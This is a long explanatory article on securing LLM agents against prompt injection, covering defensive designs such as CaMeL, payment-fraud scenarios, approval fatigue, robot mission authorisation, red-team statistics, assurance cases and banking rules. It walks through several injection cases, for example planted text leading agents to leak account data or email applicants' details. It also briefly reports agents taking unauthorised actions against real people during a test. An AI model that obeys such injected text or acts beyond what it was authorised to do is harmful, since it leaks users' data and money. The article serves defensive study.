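*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for one version of this rule. In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has her account number in its memory and a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker's server. If the software withdraws the fetching tool when the agent opens the email, the model can still try to call it, but the call fails.

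The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It shows that if the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, an injection cannot leak anything the agent would not have disclosed anyway. Waiting until just before the agent opens a secret file is too late, because an injection can already have sent out whatever was in the agent's memory. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and it covers leaks but not other unwanted actions.

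If sending is one of the tools an agent loses, it can't read an email and then reply to it. Dongol points out that software that denied every call would also pass the security test, so designers have to measure usefulness separately. Withdrawing tools also has no effect on what the assistant tells the customer, and the attack on bunq needed only a false message on the screen.

### Six designs and what they give up

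Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six designs that restrict what an agent can do, each giving up some usefulness for security.

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot react to results, and developers must foresee every kind of request |
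| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | The agent cannot change course, and hostile text can still alter what goes into a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must split into such answers, and a document can still falsify its own |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | The first model has to work with values it cannot see, and those values may be false |
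| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | The model must anticipate what the data will look like, and false values remain possible |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of the request |

Suppose a company's agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, an injection in any file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The most a hostile file can do is get itself included, and its author could achieve that without an injection by writing a convincing invoice.

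Context minimisation deals mainly with direct injection. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search and then deletes the customer's words, so the model writes its reply with the real price in its context but not the instruction.

### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known example of writing the program first is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a customer uploads a plumber's invoice for 240 euros and tells the assistant to pay it.

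1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary code runs this program. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and can only return values.
3. The code labels each value with its origin. The account number and amount are marked as coming from the invoice, and anything calculated from them gets the same label.
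4. Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with a set of policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who has no right to see it.

Suppose the invoice also contains hidden text telling the assistant to email the customer's balance to a stranger. The text may completely deceive the second model, but that model has no email tool. The program has no step for sending email either, and nothing in the invoice can add one. If the program already contains a choice, such as paying today if the bill is overdue, the invoice can still affect which branch the program takes.

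In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. Two injections succeeded against CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that in one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, and CaMeL does not claim to prevent this kind of attack. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's words in the answer as a success.

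The drop in completed tasks can be much larger than seven percentage points. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. It completed 67 and 71 per cent of the tasks without the policy checks, but only 37.5 per cent on both models with them, because the policies ruled out many legitimate tasks. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished. But in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the program would normally never contain, so planning first was generally enough to stop the attack without the checks.

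### What later systems have improved

Garby and colleagues also found cases where CaMeL's labels fail to track data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the customer's balance is below 10,000 euros. A variable that stays at "no" reveals that the balance is at least 10,000 euros, but CaMeL labels the variable as private only when the program changes it. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that closes such gaps and proved its security properties with a proof checker.

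The agent Randori first runs its program on invented data, so that it can correct mistakes before it handles real data. The planning model may also approve particular uses of outside data in advance, such as putting an amount from a file into a payment. With its checks always on, Randori completed 65 to 75 per cent of the banking tasks, depending on the model. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave it to three agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injection and added a step to email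 the applicants' details to an outsider.

The repair sends instructions and data separately, so the next planning model sees only the instructions. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

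Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. These tests had no policies switched on, so they don't measure the drawback of policies that Garby and colleagues found at the simulated bank.

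Some work is hard to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises designs like CaMeL as too rigid. In its system, a separate worker handles each tool call and returns only a short answer in a fixed format, and the main agent can then choose its next step. Attacks succeeded 0.78 per cent of the time in AgentDojo, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than an undefended one. The drawback of this flexibility is that an answer derived from a stranger's text can influence what the agent does next.

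CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run. Such a rule could, for example, require the agent to eventually report every payment it makes.

A company with an existing agent would have to rebuild much of it to use CaMeL. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that a company could add to an agent already in use. The software monitors the operations that the agent's programs request from the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and stops those that do not fit what the user asked for. It blocked an average of 74.1 per cent of attacks across four models, a much weaker result than CaMeL's.

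### When the account number itself is false

Suppose the thief leaves out the hidden instruction and replaces the plumber's account number with their own. The planning model writes the same program as before. The second model extracts the number correctly, the code makes the payment, and the thief receives 240 euros even though every component worked as designed. Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

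A policy could forbid any payment to an account number that came from an uploaded file. This would stop the thief but also prevent the customer from paying genuine invoices. When Randori did not have permission to approve such uses of a file in advance, it blocked the attack but could no longer do the tasks that involved acting on a file.

A better rule treats the account number differently from the amount. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a defence called ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it comes from the user, a source the user has authorised or a reliable record. The assistant could take the amount from the invoice and the account number from the customer's saved payees. A thief who altered the invoice could then at worst make the customer overpay the plumber. The rule doesn't help with a new plumber, and it fails if an earlier injection has added the thief's account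 to the saved payees.

For a new payee, the bank can compare the name the customer expects with the name on the receiving account. The expected name has to come from the customer. If the assistant copies it from an invoice, a thief can put the name of their own account there and the two will match. Even then, a thief might open an account in a name very close to the real payee's.

A limit on first payments to a new account would cap the loss even if the system didn't identify the thief. A limit of 500 euros would block a false invoice for 24,000 euros, though not the one for 240. The limit should also apply to the day's total, or the thief could split a large sum across several invoices.

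The bank could also hold the first payment to a new account for a day. The delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example if the bank messages the customer about the account or discovers that other customers have reported it. The plumber would probably not notice the missing money within a day. The delay would also make honest tradespeople wait for their money.

### Asking the customer to confirm

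The remaining safeguard, asking the customer before paying, fails if the customer only compares the account number on the screen with the one on the invoice, because the two match. To notice the fraud, the customer has to check another source, for example by calling the plumber on a number they already had.

The confirmation screen can make this more likely by stating that the customer has never paid this account and that the number came from an uploaded file. The label on the value already contains this information. Ordinary code should write the message, since a deceived model might add that the plumber recently changed banks.

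The customer also has to approve an exact payment, not just the use of the payment tool. Dongol gives the example of an agent that needs Alice's approval before it sends a message. She approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction then makes the agent use that permission to send her private data to the attacker, and the software blocks the reply she approved because the permission has been used. If the approval covered only the exact reply, the software would block the injected message instead.

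Even approval of an exact action depends on people reading what they approve, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions, and that even an alert user may miss private data that an injection has encoded in invisible characters in an email.

An attacker who controls the model can also keep asking. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of harmful requests at first and becomes less careful with each one. Leaving out the extra fatigue from legitimate requests, the chance of catching a harmful request after k earlier ones is

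0.9 × 0.93^k

After ten earlier requests, this has fallen to 44 per cent. When the simulated reviewer was the only safeguard, the attacker always eventually got a severe action approved. Even a reviewer who never became less careful let one through in 92.6 per cent of cases. These figures come from assumptions about how people behave, not from observing them.

One remedy is for the software to refuse all further requests automatically after a fixed number. This limits the risk, but the remaining risk may still be high. If a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each harmful request, an attacker who can make three has a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

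Asking for approval less often also helps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents needed approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often, while completing the same share of tasks, if they tracked where data came from and asked only when a call broke a policy. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, asking for approval of the most serious actions gave no extra protection beyond the strictest code check, which had already blocked all the harmful ones. Asking about smaller actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm by 62 per cent.

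### Speed, force and zone limits

A robot usually cannot wait for a person to approve each movement, but it can have limits that work independently of the model. A separate controller can measure an arm's speed and force and cut the power if either is too high. It can also keep a mobile robot out of an area marked on a map, or slow the robot when a person comes near. These limits apply whatever the reason for the movement, so a sign that deceives the model doesn't change them. An independent distance sensor and brake could have stopped the small robot car in the corridor, even though the sign had made GPT-4o order it forward.

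The limits must be independent of the model. If the model can change the maximum speed, an injection may be able to change it too. If the controller gets its distance readings through the same messages as the model, an attacker who falsifies those messages can mislead both. The limits must also suit the task, because a speed that is safe for carrying towels may be too fast for carrying a hot drink.

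### The wrong mission within the safety limits

A robot can obey all these limits and still do something nobody asked it to do. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot taking a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera sees a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The robot drives slowly to Station 103 without hitting anybody and delivers the medicine to the wrong place.

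AuthGuard-R checks whether the operator authorised an action. A separate check covers whether the action is safe. Software first turns the operator's request into a mission that specifies the robot, package, destination, permitted areas, tools and deadline. The operator then confirms the mission and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone changes the mission.

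The language model then plans the route and proposes actions. Ordinary code puts each action into a standard form and compares it with the signed mission. In the notation of Chepuri and Srivastava, the robot carries out action a only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows when the robot is in state s at time t. S(s, a) is 1 if action a is physically safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. Driving to Station 103 is physically safe, but the mission doesn't allow it because the signed destination is Station 101. The notice may influence what the model proposes, but it cannot change the mission. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

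Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were safe but unauthorised. A safety check alone accepted all 11, but the two checks together rejected them and accepted seven legitimate actions. In another 240 attacks, two language models received false instructions through sources such as signs and speech transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 attempts and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these unauthorised actions.

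This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests counted an action as unauthorised if it broke the signed mission, which is exactly what the code checks. The tests also used written actions, with no robot or physical simulator. Early on, the mission allowed the robot to return to its base, but the researchers had forgotten to require a trusted reading that its battery was low. When an attack led the model to propose returning, AuthGuard-R approved the action, because it can enforce only the restrictions written into the mission. It would also approve the wrong action if the robot mistook one room for another.

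### When stopping is dangerous

AuthGuard-R rejects any ordinary action it cannot verify. A robot delivering medicine in a wide corridor would then usually wait, which is safe unless the medicine is needed urgently.

For other machines, such as a car in a fast lane, stopping can cause the injury. A robot arm has to let go if it has trapped someone's hand, but keep its grip if it is holding a heavy load above someone. The designer has to choose a safe response for each situation in advance, because a single emergency stop may not be enough.

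Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked place or calling for help. Each would be available only under narrow conditions, which should depend on sensors that an attacker cannot easily influence. Otherwise, a false warning could trigger the emergency action. In the battery mistake, for example, the attack led to approval of a return to base that would have been sensible if the battery had really been low.

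The robot also needs a safe response when the checking software fails. If AuthGuard-R crashes, the controller must not start accepting the model's commands directly. A single slow check at the wrong moment may also disrupt a movement, even if the average delay is tiny.

### When there is no action to block

Many medical assistants only display text, so there may be no tool call for software to block. If a doctor asks what dose of a drug a patient takes, and a forged letter in the record gives the wrong dose, a CaMeL-style program would extract that dose and show it, as the doctor asked. Hiding everything from outside letters would make the assistant much less useful.

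The same problem appears in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues. Even with the strictest check, an attacker in full control of the model achieved something in 23.1 per cent of cases, such as putting false information in a report the agent was allowed to write. The average harm was only 0.69 out of 10 because they scored harm by the tool involved. Writing a file counted as 3, even though a false report in a hospital could be among the worst outcomes.

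Code can help more when advice becomes a medical order. It can reject a prescription above the maximum dose, or for a drug on the patient's allergy list, but a plausible dose of the wrong drug would pass these checks. For answers that remain text, software can show the source of each statement, so a doctor can see that a dose appears in an outside letter but not in the hospital's own prescriptions.

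Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a stricter design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model finds the relevant passages in the official leaflet, and the software displays only those passages, word for word. The model cannot invent a reassuring sentence, but a manipulated question might still make it leave out a warning about who should not take the drug. If the source were a patient's letters instead of the leaflet, this design would reproduce the forged dose exactly, and the doctor would still have to check it against another record.

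## What evidence would show that a system is safe enough?

A bank or hospital that has put limits around its model still has to decide whether to deploy the system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power justify such decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard definition, under which the system must work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". An assurance case for a bank's assistant therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe to use in a hospital.

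Whoever makes the case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "no stranger can use this assistant to take a customer's money". They split it into smaller claims, explain why these would be enough to make it true, and keep splitting until they can support each claim directly with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that evidence means data or results, not further claims. A record of attacks on a model and their results therefore counts as evidence, but a supplier's assurance that the model is robust does not.

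### A case for an assistant that reads balances

Suppose a bank's assistant answers questions about balances and cannot make payments. Its tool returns the customer's balance and the last few payments with their messages. The bank wants to show that nobody can use the assistant to take money, learn someone else's balance or deceive the customer.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot pay | It has no payment tool, and its login to the bank's server allows only reading | Staff send payment requests with that login, and the server refuses them all |
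| One customer cannot read another's balance | The server takes the customer's identity from the session token | Staff request other customers' accounts, and the server refuses |
| The balance does not leave the app | The assistant cannot send messages, and the app shows answers as plain text without loading links or pictures | Staff feed hostile output to the app and watch its network traffic |
| No stranger can put a false message in an answer | The model has learned to ignore instructions in payment messages | 300 test injections, none successful |

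The last claim depends on how the model behaves, and it is the one that failed at bunq. The other three would hold even if an attacker chose every word the model wrote.

The bank can make the last claim depend on ordinary code too. The software removes payment messages from the model's input, and the model may return only the name of one of the customer's accounts. Code then looks up the balance and writes the sentence that the customer reads. The bank can now argue that the customer never sees text from the model. To test this, staff can replace the model with a program that returns each permitted account name in turn, followed by a lot of invalid output, and check that the app displays either a standard sentence or an error. They do not have to guess what an attacker might write. However, the assistant can no longer explain what a payment was for.

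This argument still depends on the code being correct. Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on a missing check in ordinary code, so the bank has to test its code as carefully as its model.

A mathematical proof can also serve as evidence, if the reviewer reads what it covers. Dongol checks some designs against only one attack each, so a verdict of "secure" does not mean that those designs stop other injections. The definition of security also matters. In one of Dongol's cases, an agent was already going to post a secret report on a public page, and an injection made it send the report by another route. This counts as secure under the definition because the secret would have come out either way. A bank that cares who receives the report would need a stricter definition.

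### What 300 failed attacks can support

Suppose the bank keeps the original design and relies on its 300 failed injections. If each attack had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, all 300 would fail about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no successes can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For n attacks with success rate p, setting the chance that all fail, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 gives approximately

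p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of trials for several rates. The last column shows the expected number of victims at each rate if an attacker attacked each of a million customers once.

| Upper bound on the success rate | Failed attacks needed | Victims per million customers at that rate |
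|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

How many trials a bank needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur considers a tester who must decide whether the success rate is p or only half of p. A run of n failures multiplies the odds of the worse possibility by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If releasing an unsafe system does L times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the tester should release a system only once the odds that it is unsafe have fallen to 1/L. With L at 100 and even odds at the start, this takes 915 failed attacks when p is 1 per cent, and 92,097 when p is 1 in 10,000.

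All these numbers assume independent trials, and test attacks often come in families of near-copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large haul of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Kaur gives a rough correction for families of m attacks whose results have correlation ρ:

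effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the bank's 300 attacks come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 88 independent attacks. The upper bound on the attack success rate then rises from 1 to about 3.4 per cent. The 720 failed attacks on Anthropic's coding agent seem to have been 72 scenarios run ten times each. The bound would be 0.4 per cent if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4 per cent if the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result. Neither bound accounts for Rehberger's later attack, which succeeded more than half the time.

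### Why an attacker is not a random fault

The bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. Suppose Morse code always gets past an assistant and nothing else does, and one test attack in 10,000 uses Morse code. A sample of 300 will probably contain none, in which case all 300 will fail and the 1 per cent bound will be correct for that mixture. But an attacker who sends only Morse code will succeed every time. More trials from the same mixture would tighten the bound without making it apply to this attacker.

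The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measured this effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo's simulated office worked 11 per cent of the time. Experts from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then used some of the office tasks to design attacks for this model. The strongest new attack worked 81 per cent of the time on office tasks the experts had not used. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, including the bank, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

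Engineers can put a failure rate on a part such as a brake sensor because wear and heat are not timed to do the most harm. They run many identical sensors, divide the number of failures by the total hours of operation, and get a rate λ. If λ stays constant, the chance that a sensor fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). Prompt injection has no comparable λ. One sensor wearing out does not make the others fail, but an assistant might go six months without a successful attack and then fail for thousands of customers in a day after somebody posts a working text online.

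Princeton researchers have argued that agents in critical infrastructure need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). That target is sensible for ordinary work, but an agent that makes one random mistake in 100,000 tasks could still obey a particular injection every time, so a bank would have to measure reliability on ordinary tasks and resistance to injection separately.

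### Counting what experts try

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, deals with part of this problem because the attackers look for weaknesses instead of working through a list of attacks. Gray Swan ran a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare. A bank with a small budget could therefore start with attacks that have beaten models more resistant than its own.

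An expert who tries 100 injections without success, revising each one based on the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial requires a different person to start from scratch.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 failed attacks to provide as much evidence if 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed against an unsafe system. But if the team would also have broken 85 per cent of acceptable systems, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and a bank would have to estimate its own. It could ask the team to attack an older version of the assistant with a known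 hole. If the team doesn't find the hole, its failure to break the new version is only weak evidence that the new version is safe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it properly. They compare careless practice to setting three-year survival under one medical treatment against two-year survival under another. At a minimum, a bank's red-team report should include:

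| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The attacker's goal and what counted as success | A model may propose a payment that the server refuses |
| What the attackers knew and could reach | Someone who sees a filter's scores has an easier job than a thief |
| People, hours, computing budget and attempts | In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent |
| Results for each goal | Sending a harmless email and stealing all the customer's files should not share an average |
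| The unit that the testers counted | Prompts, answers and whole campaigns give different rates |
| The exact version of the model and application | The result may not hold after an update |

Kaur shows how easily a report can leave unclear whether a failure count refers to prompts or individual answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell from the card how often a single answer was harmful.

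The effort an attack takes may be a more useful measure of safety than its success rate. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from UK AISI, built the safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* around this measure. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team to get harmful answers from a chatbot and plots each member's progress against the hours spent. The developer then estimates how many people would be willing to spend that long, and how much harm they would do. One claim in the case is that the testers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. The case covers jailbreaks, and some of its safeguards would work poorly against prompt injection. For example, banning a user's account does little against someone who plants text in an invoice and never uses the assistant. But a bank could plot the same curve for injections and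 compare the cost of an attack with what a thief could steal.

### Testing the whole application

A model's published score doesn't cover most of what went wrong in the real banking cases. Positive Security's attack needed a browser that turned the model's output into code, so no test of the model alone would have found it. Testers have to attack the assembled product through the routes a stranger could use. At a bank, they would send test accounts small payments with attack text that fits the real limits on length and characters, upload invoices, and check what appears on the customer's screen.

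Testers should also run the product for a long time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that passing controlled injection tests does not show that an agent will remain resilient when it repeatedly retrieves and transforms hostile text. For example, an assistant might ignore an instruction in a payment message but copy it into a saved summary, then treat that summary as its own note a week later.

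An update can invalidate this evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases assume a stable design with known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. A new model may resist all the old attacks but be vulnerable to a new one, so the bank has to repeat the old tests and also pay experts to look for new attacks. It should do the same after changing the prompt, a filter or a tool. An automatic test that posted a payment order from Grok's account after every change would have shown Bankr's developers that they had lost their safeguard.

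The second design of the balance assistant takes much less work to keep up to date. If the bank replaces the model, the tests of the code remain valid as long as the code and its permissions stay the same. Staff would only have to check that the new model chooses the right account.

### Evidence from a system in use

David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works, so failed calls may reveal the attack early. The balance assistant has no payment tool, so if it tries to call one, something is wrong. The bank should look for these failures in likely victims' accounts and in the accounts of attackers who may be testing injections on themselves. The logs will contain private data, so the bank needs to protect them too.

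A quiet log is weak evidence unless the monitoring works. If monitoring notices a share d of successful attacks and has noticed none in n attempts, the rule of three gives

p = 3 / (n × d)

If monitoring catches only one in ten successful attacks, the bound is ten times worse than if it caught them all. To estimate d, the share of successful attacks that are caught, the bank can plant harmless imitations of successful attacks in test accounts and count how many its staff notice. The number of attempts, n, is harder to know, because ordinary payments with no injections in them don't test the system's resistance to attack, even if there are a million of them.

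NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, give voluntary advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The agencies recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, a means of stopping agents quickly, and criteria for recording near misses. At a bank, a payment call that was stopped only because the server refused it would be a near miss. However, the agencies define a "control incident" as covering only actions that nobody instructed, and a footnote treats an agent under prompt injection as following instructions. A bank that used this definition for its own records would leave out prompt injections, the attacks it most needs to count.

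UK AISI had to use its own incident plan on 28 July 2026, when staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. In ten of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that figure gives little indication of how long the agents had been active. The incident shows the kind of record that an operator can produce, although it did not involve prompt injection.

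Reviewers look for gaps like this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a hypothetical claim that a developer can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The argument adds up the time each step takes, but a reviewer might ask whether there could be delays between steps. The quick repair at Positive Security's bank likewise looks slower when measured from the first report instead of the reminder.

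Clymer and colleagues include response times in their safety case. The developer in their example keeps attacking the system after release, forecasts the risk one month ahead, and promises to correct or restrict the system within a month if the forecast approaches the limit. A month would be far too long for a bank, where an attacker could use a working injection on every customer in an afternoon.

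The US is still developing guidance on how to measure agent security. CAISI (2026) asked for suitable methods in January, and NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy would give testers a common vocabulary, but each organisation still has to decide which test results are good enough.

### Who may accept the remaining risk?

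Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards are in place. David C writes that the people who own this risk need to know that no product can eliminate prompt injection. The owner should be a manager who answers for the losses and has the authority to switch the system off. The developers can describe the risk, but they are poorly placed to own it because they have an interest in releasing what they built. So is the model's supplier, which does not know what the bank has connected to the model. A useful risk acceptance would state the largest loss the bank is prepared to bear, the model version covered, and the events that would end the acceptance.

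Managers who deploy medical AI or robots accept a risk on behalf of other people, so they need stronger evidence of safety than a bank does, and someone independent should review it. A bank can cover most of a customer's financial loss by promising a refund, but a hospital can't bear an injury in a patient's place, and passers-by haven't agreed to the risk of being near a robot.

David C advises against using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable. A manager can apply this advice by imagining that a stranger controls the model for a day and asking what harm could follow. With the second balance assistant, the stranger could make it show the wrong account, labelled with that account's correct name. With an agent allowed to pay any amount to anyone, the stranger could empty accounts, and no score on an injection test would make that tolerable. The bank can add limits until the possible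 harm is tolerable, or use something other than an LLM. For example, a button would satisfy most customers who want to see their balance. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, thinks engineers choose LLMs partly because they are easy to use for everything, when a more specialised AI might suit the task better.

Not using an LLM also carries risks. A doctor without an AI assistant may miss an allergy on page 90 of a patient's record, and an assurance case that covers only attacks leaves out this kind of harm.

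### A fair comparison with human staff

Criminals also deceive bank clerks with forged invoices and nurses with false phone calls, so it seems unfair to demand that an AI never be deceived. A hospital that would accept a certain rate of error from its staff needs a reason to reject a system that makes fewer errors.

To find out whether a clerk or a model does better, researchers would have to give both the same job and have the same attackers target each with equal time, money and knowledge. Both would keep their normal safeguards, such as a second signature for large payments. The researchers would count the successful attacks and measure the harm from each, along with how much legitimate work the clerk and the model completed or wrongly refused. Comparing a clerk's error rate in a routine phishing exercise with a model's rate against expert attackers would repeat the mistake that Chouldechova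 and colleagues describe.

Clerks and an assistant could be fooled at the same average rate and still pose very different risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 per cent of clerks obey a forged email. If a thief sends it to 1,000 clerks, about 30 obey, and some of the other 970 may report it. Suppose also that an assistant obeys only one wording in 1,000. The thief can practise on their own account until they find that wording, then use it on every customer, because all of them have the same assistant. The comparison should therefore include the worst day as well as the average one, and how soon somebody reports the attack.

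An AI assistant may still be safer than a human clerk, because it does not get tired and the bank can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining 1,000 clerks takes months. But banks assume that clerks can be deceived, so they limit what one clerk can pay, require a colleague's approval above that limit and keep records that the clerk cannot alter. An assistant that is as easy to deceive as a clerk needs controls at least as strict.

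## What do the rules for banks, medical devices and vehicles require?

As of December 2026, the main laws on banks, medical devices and vehicles cover prompt injection only through general duties to manage cyber risk. None mentions it by name. The sectors differ mostly in when someone outside the company checks its work. Carmakers and makers of regulated medical devices usually have to satisfy an outside body before they can sell a product. A bank can usually release an assistant without outside approval and answer to its supervisor later.

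Regulators supplement laws with guidance on what they expect, which may or may not carry penalties. Engineers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Banks

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and regulators expect banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong. A bank keeps a list of its models, has each one checked by staff who did not build it, and monitors how it performs. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing this risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

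The guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applications, but not an assistant that reads payment references from strangers. This exclusion matters less because the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk management expectations for banks still apply to generative AI. Federal standards already require banks to protect customer data and oversee their suppliers. A bank must also tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has happened.

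No US banking rule sets a test that an AI assistant has to pass. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In April the regulators said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, and the request may lead to more specific guidance.

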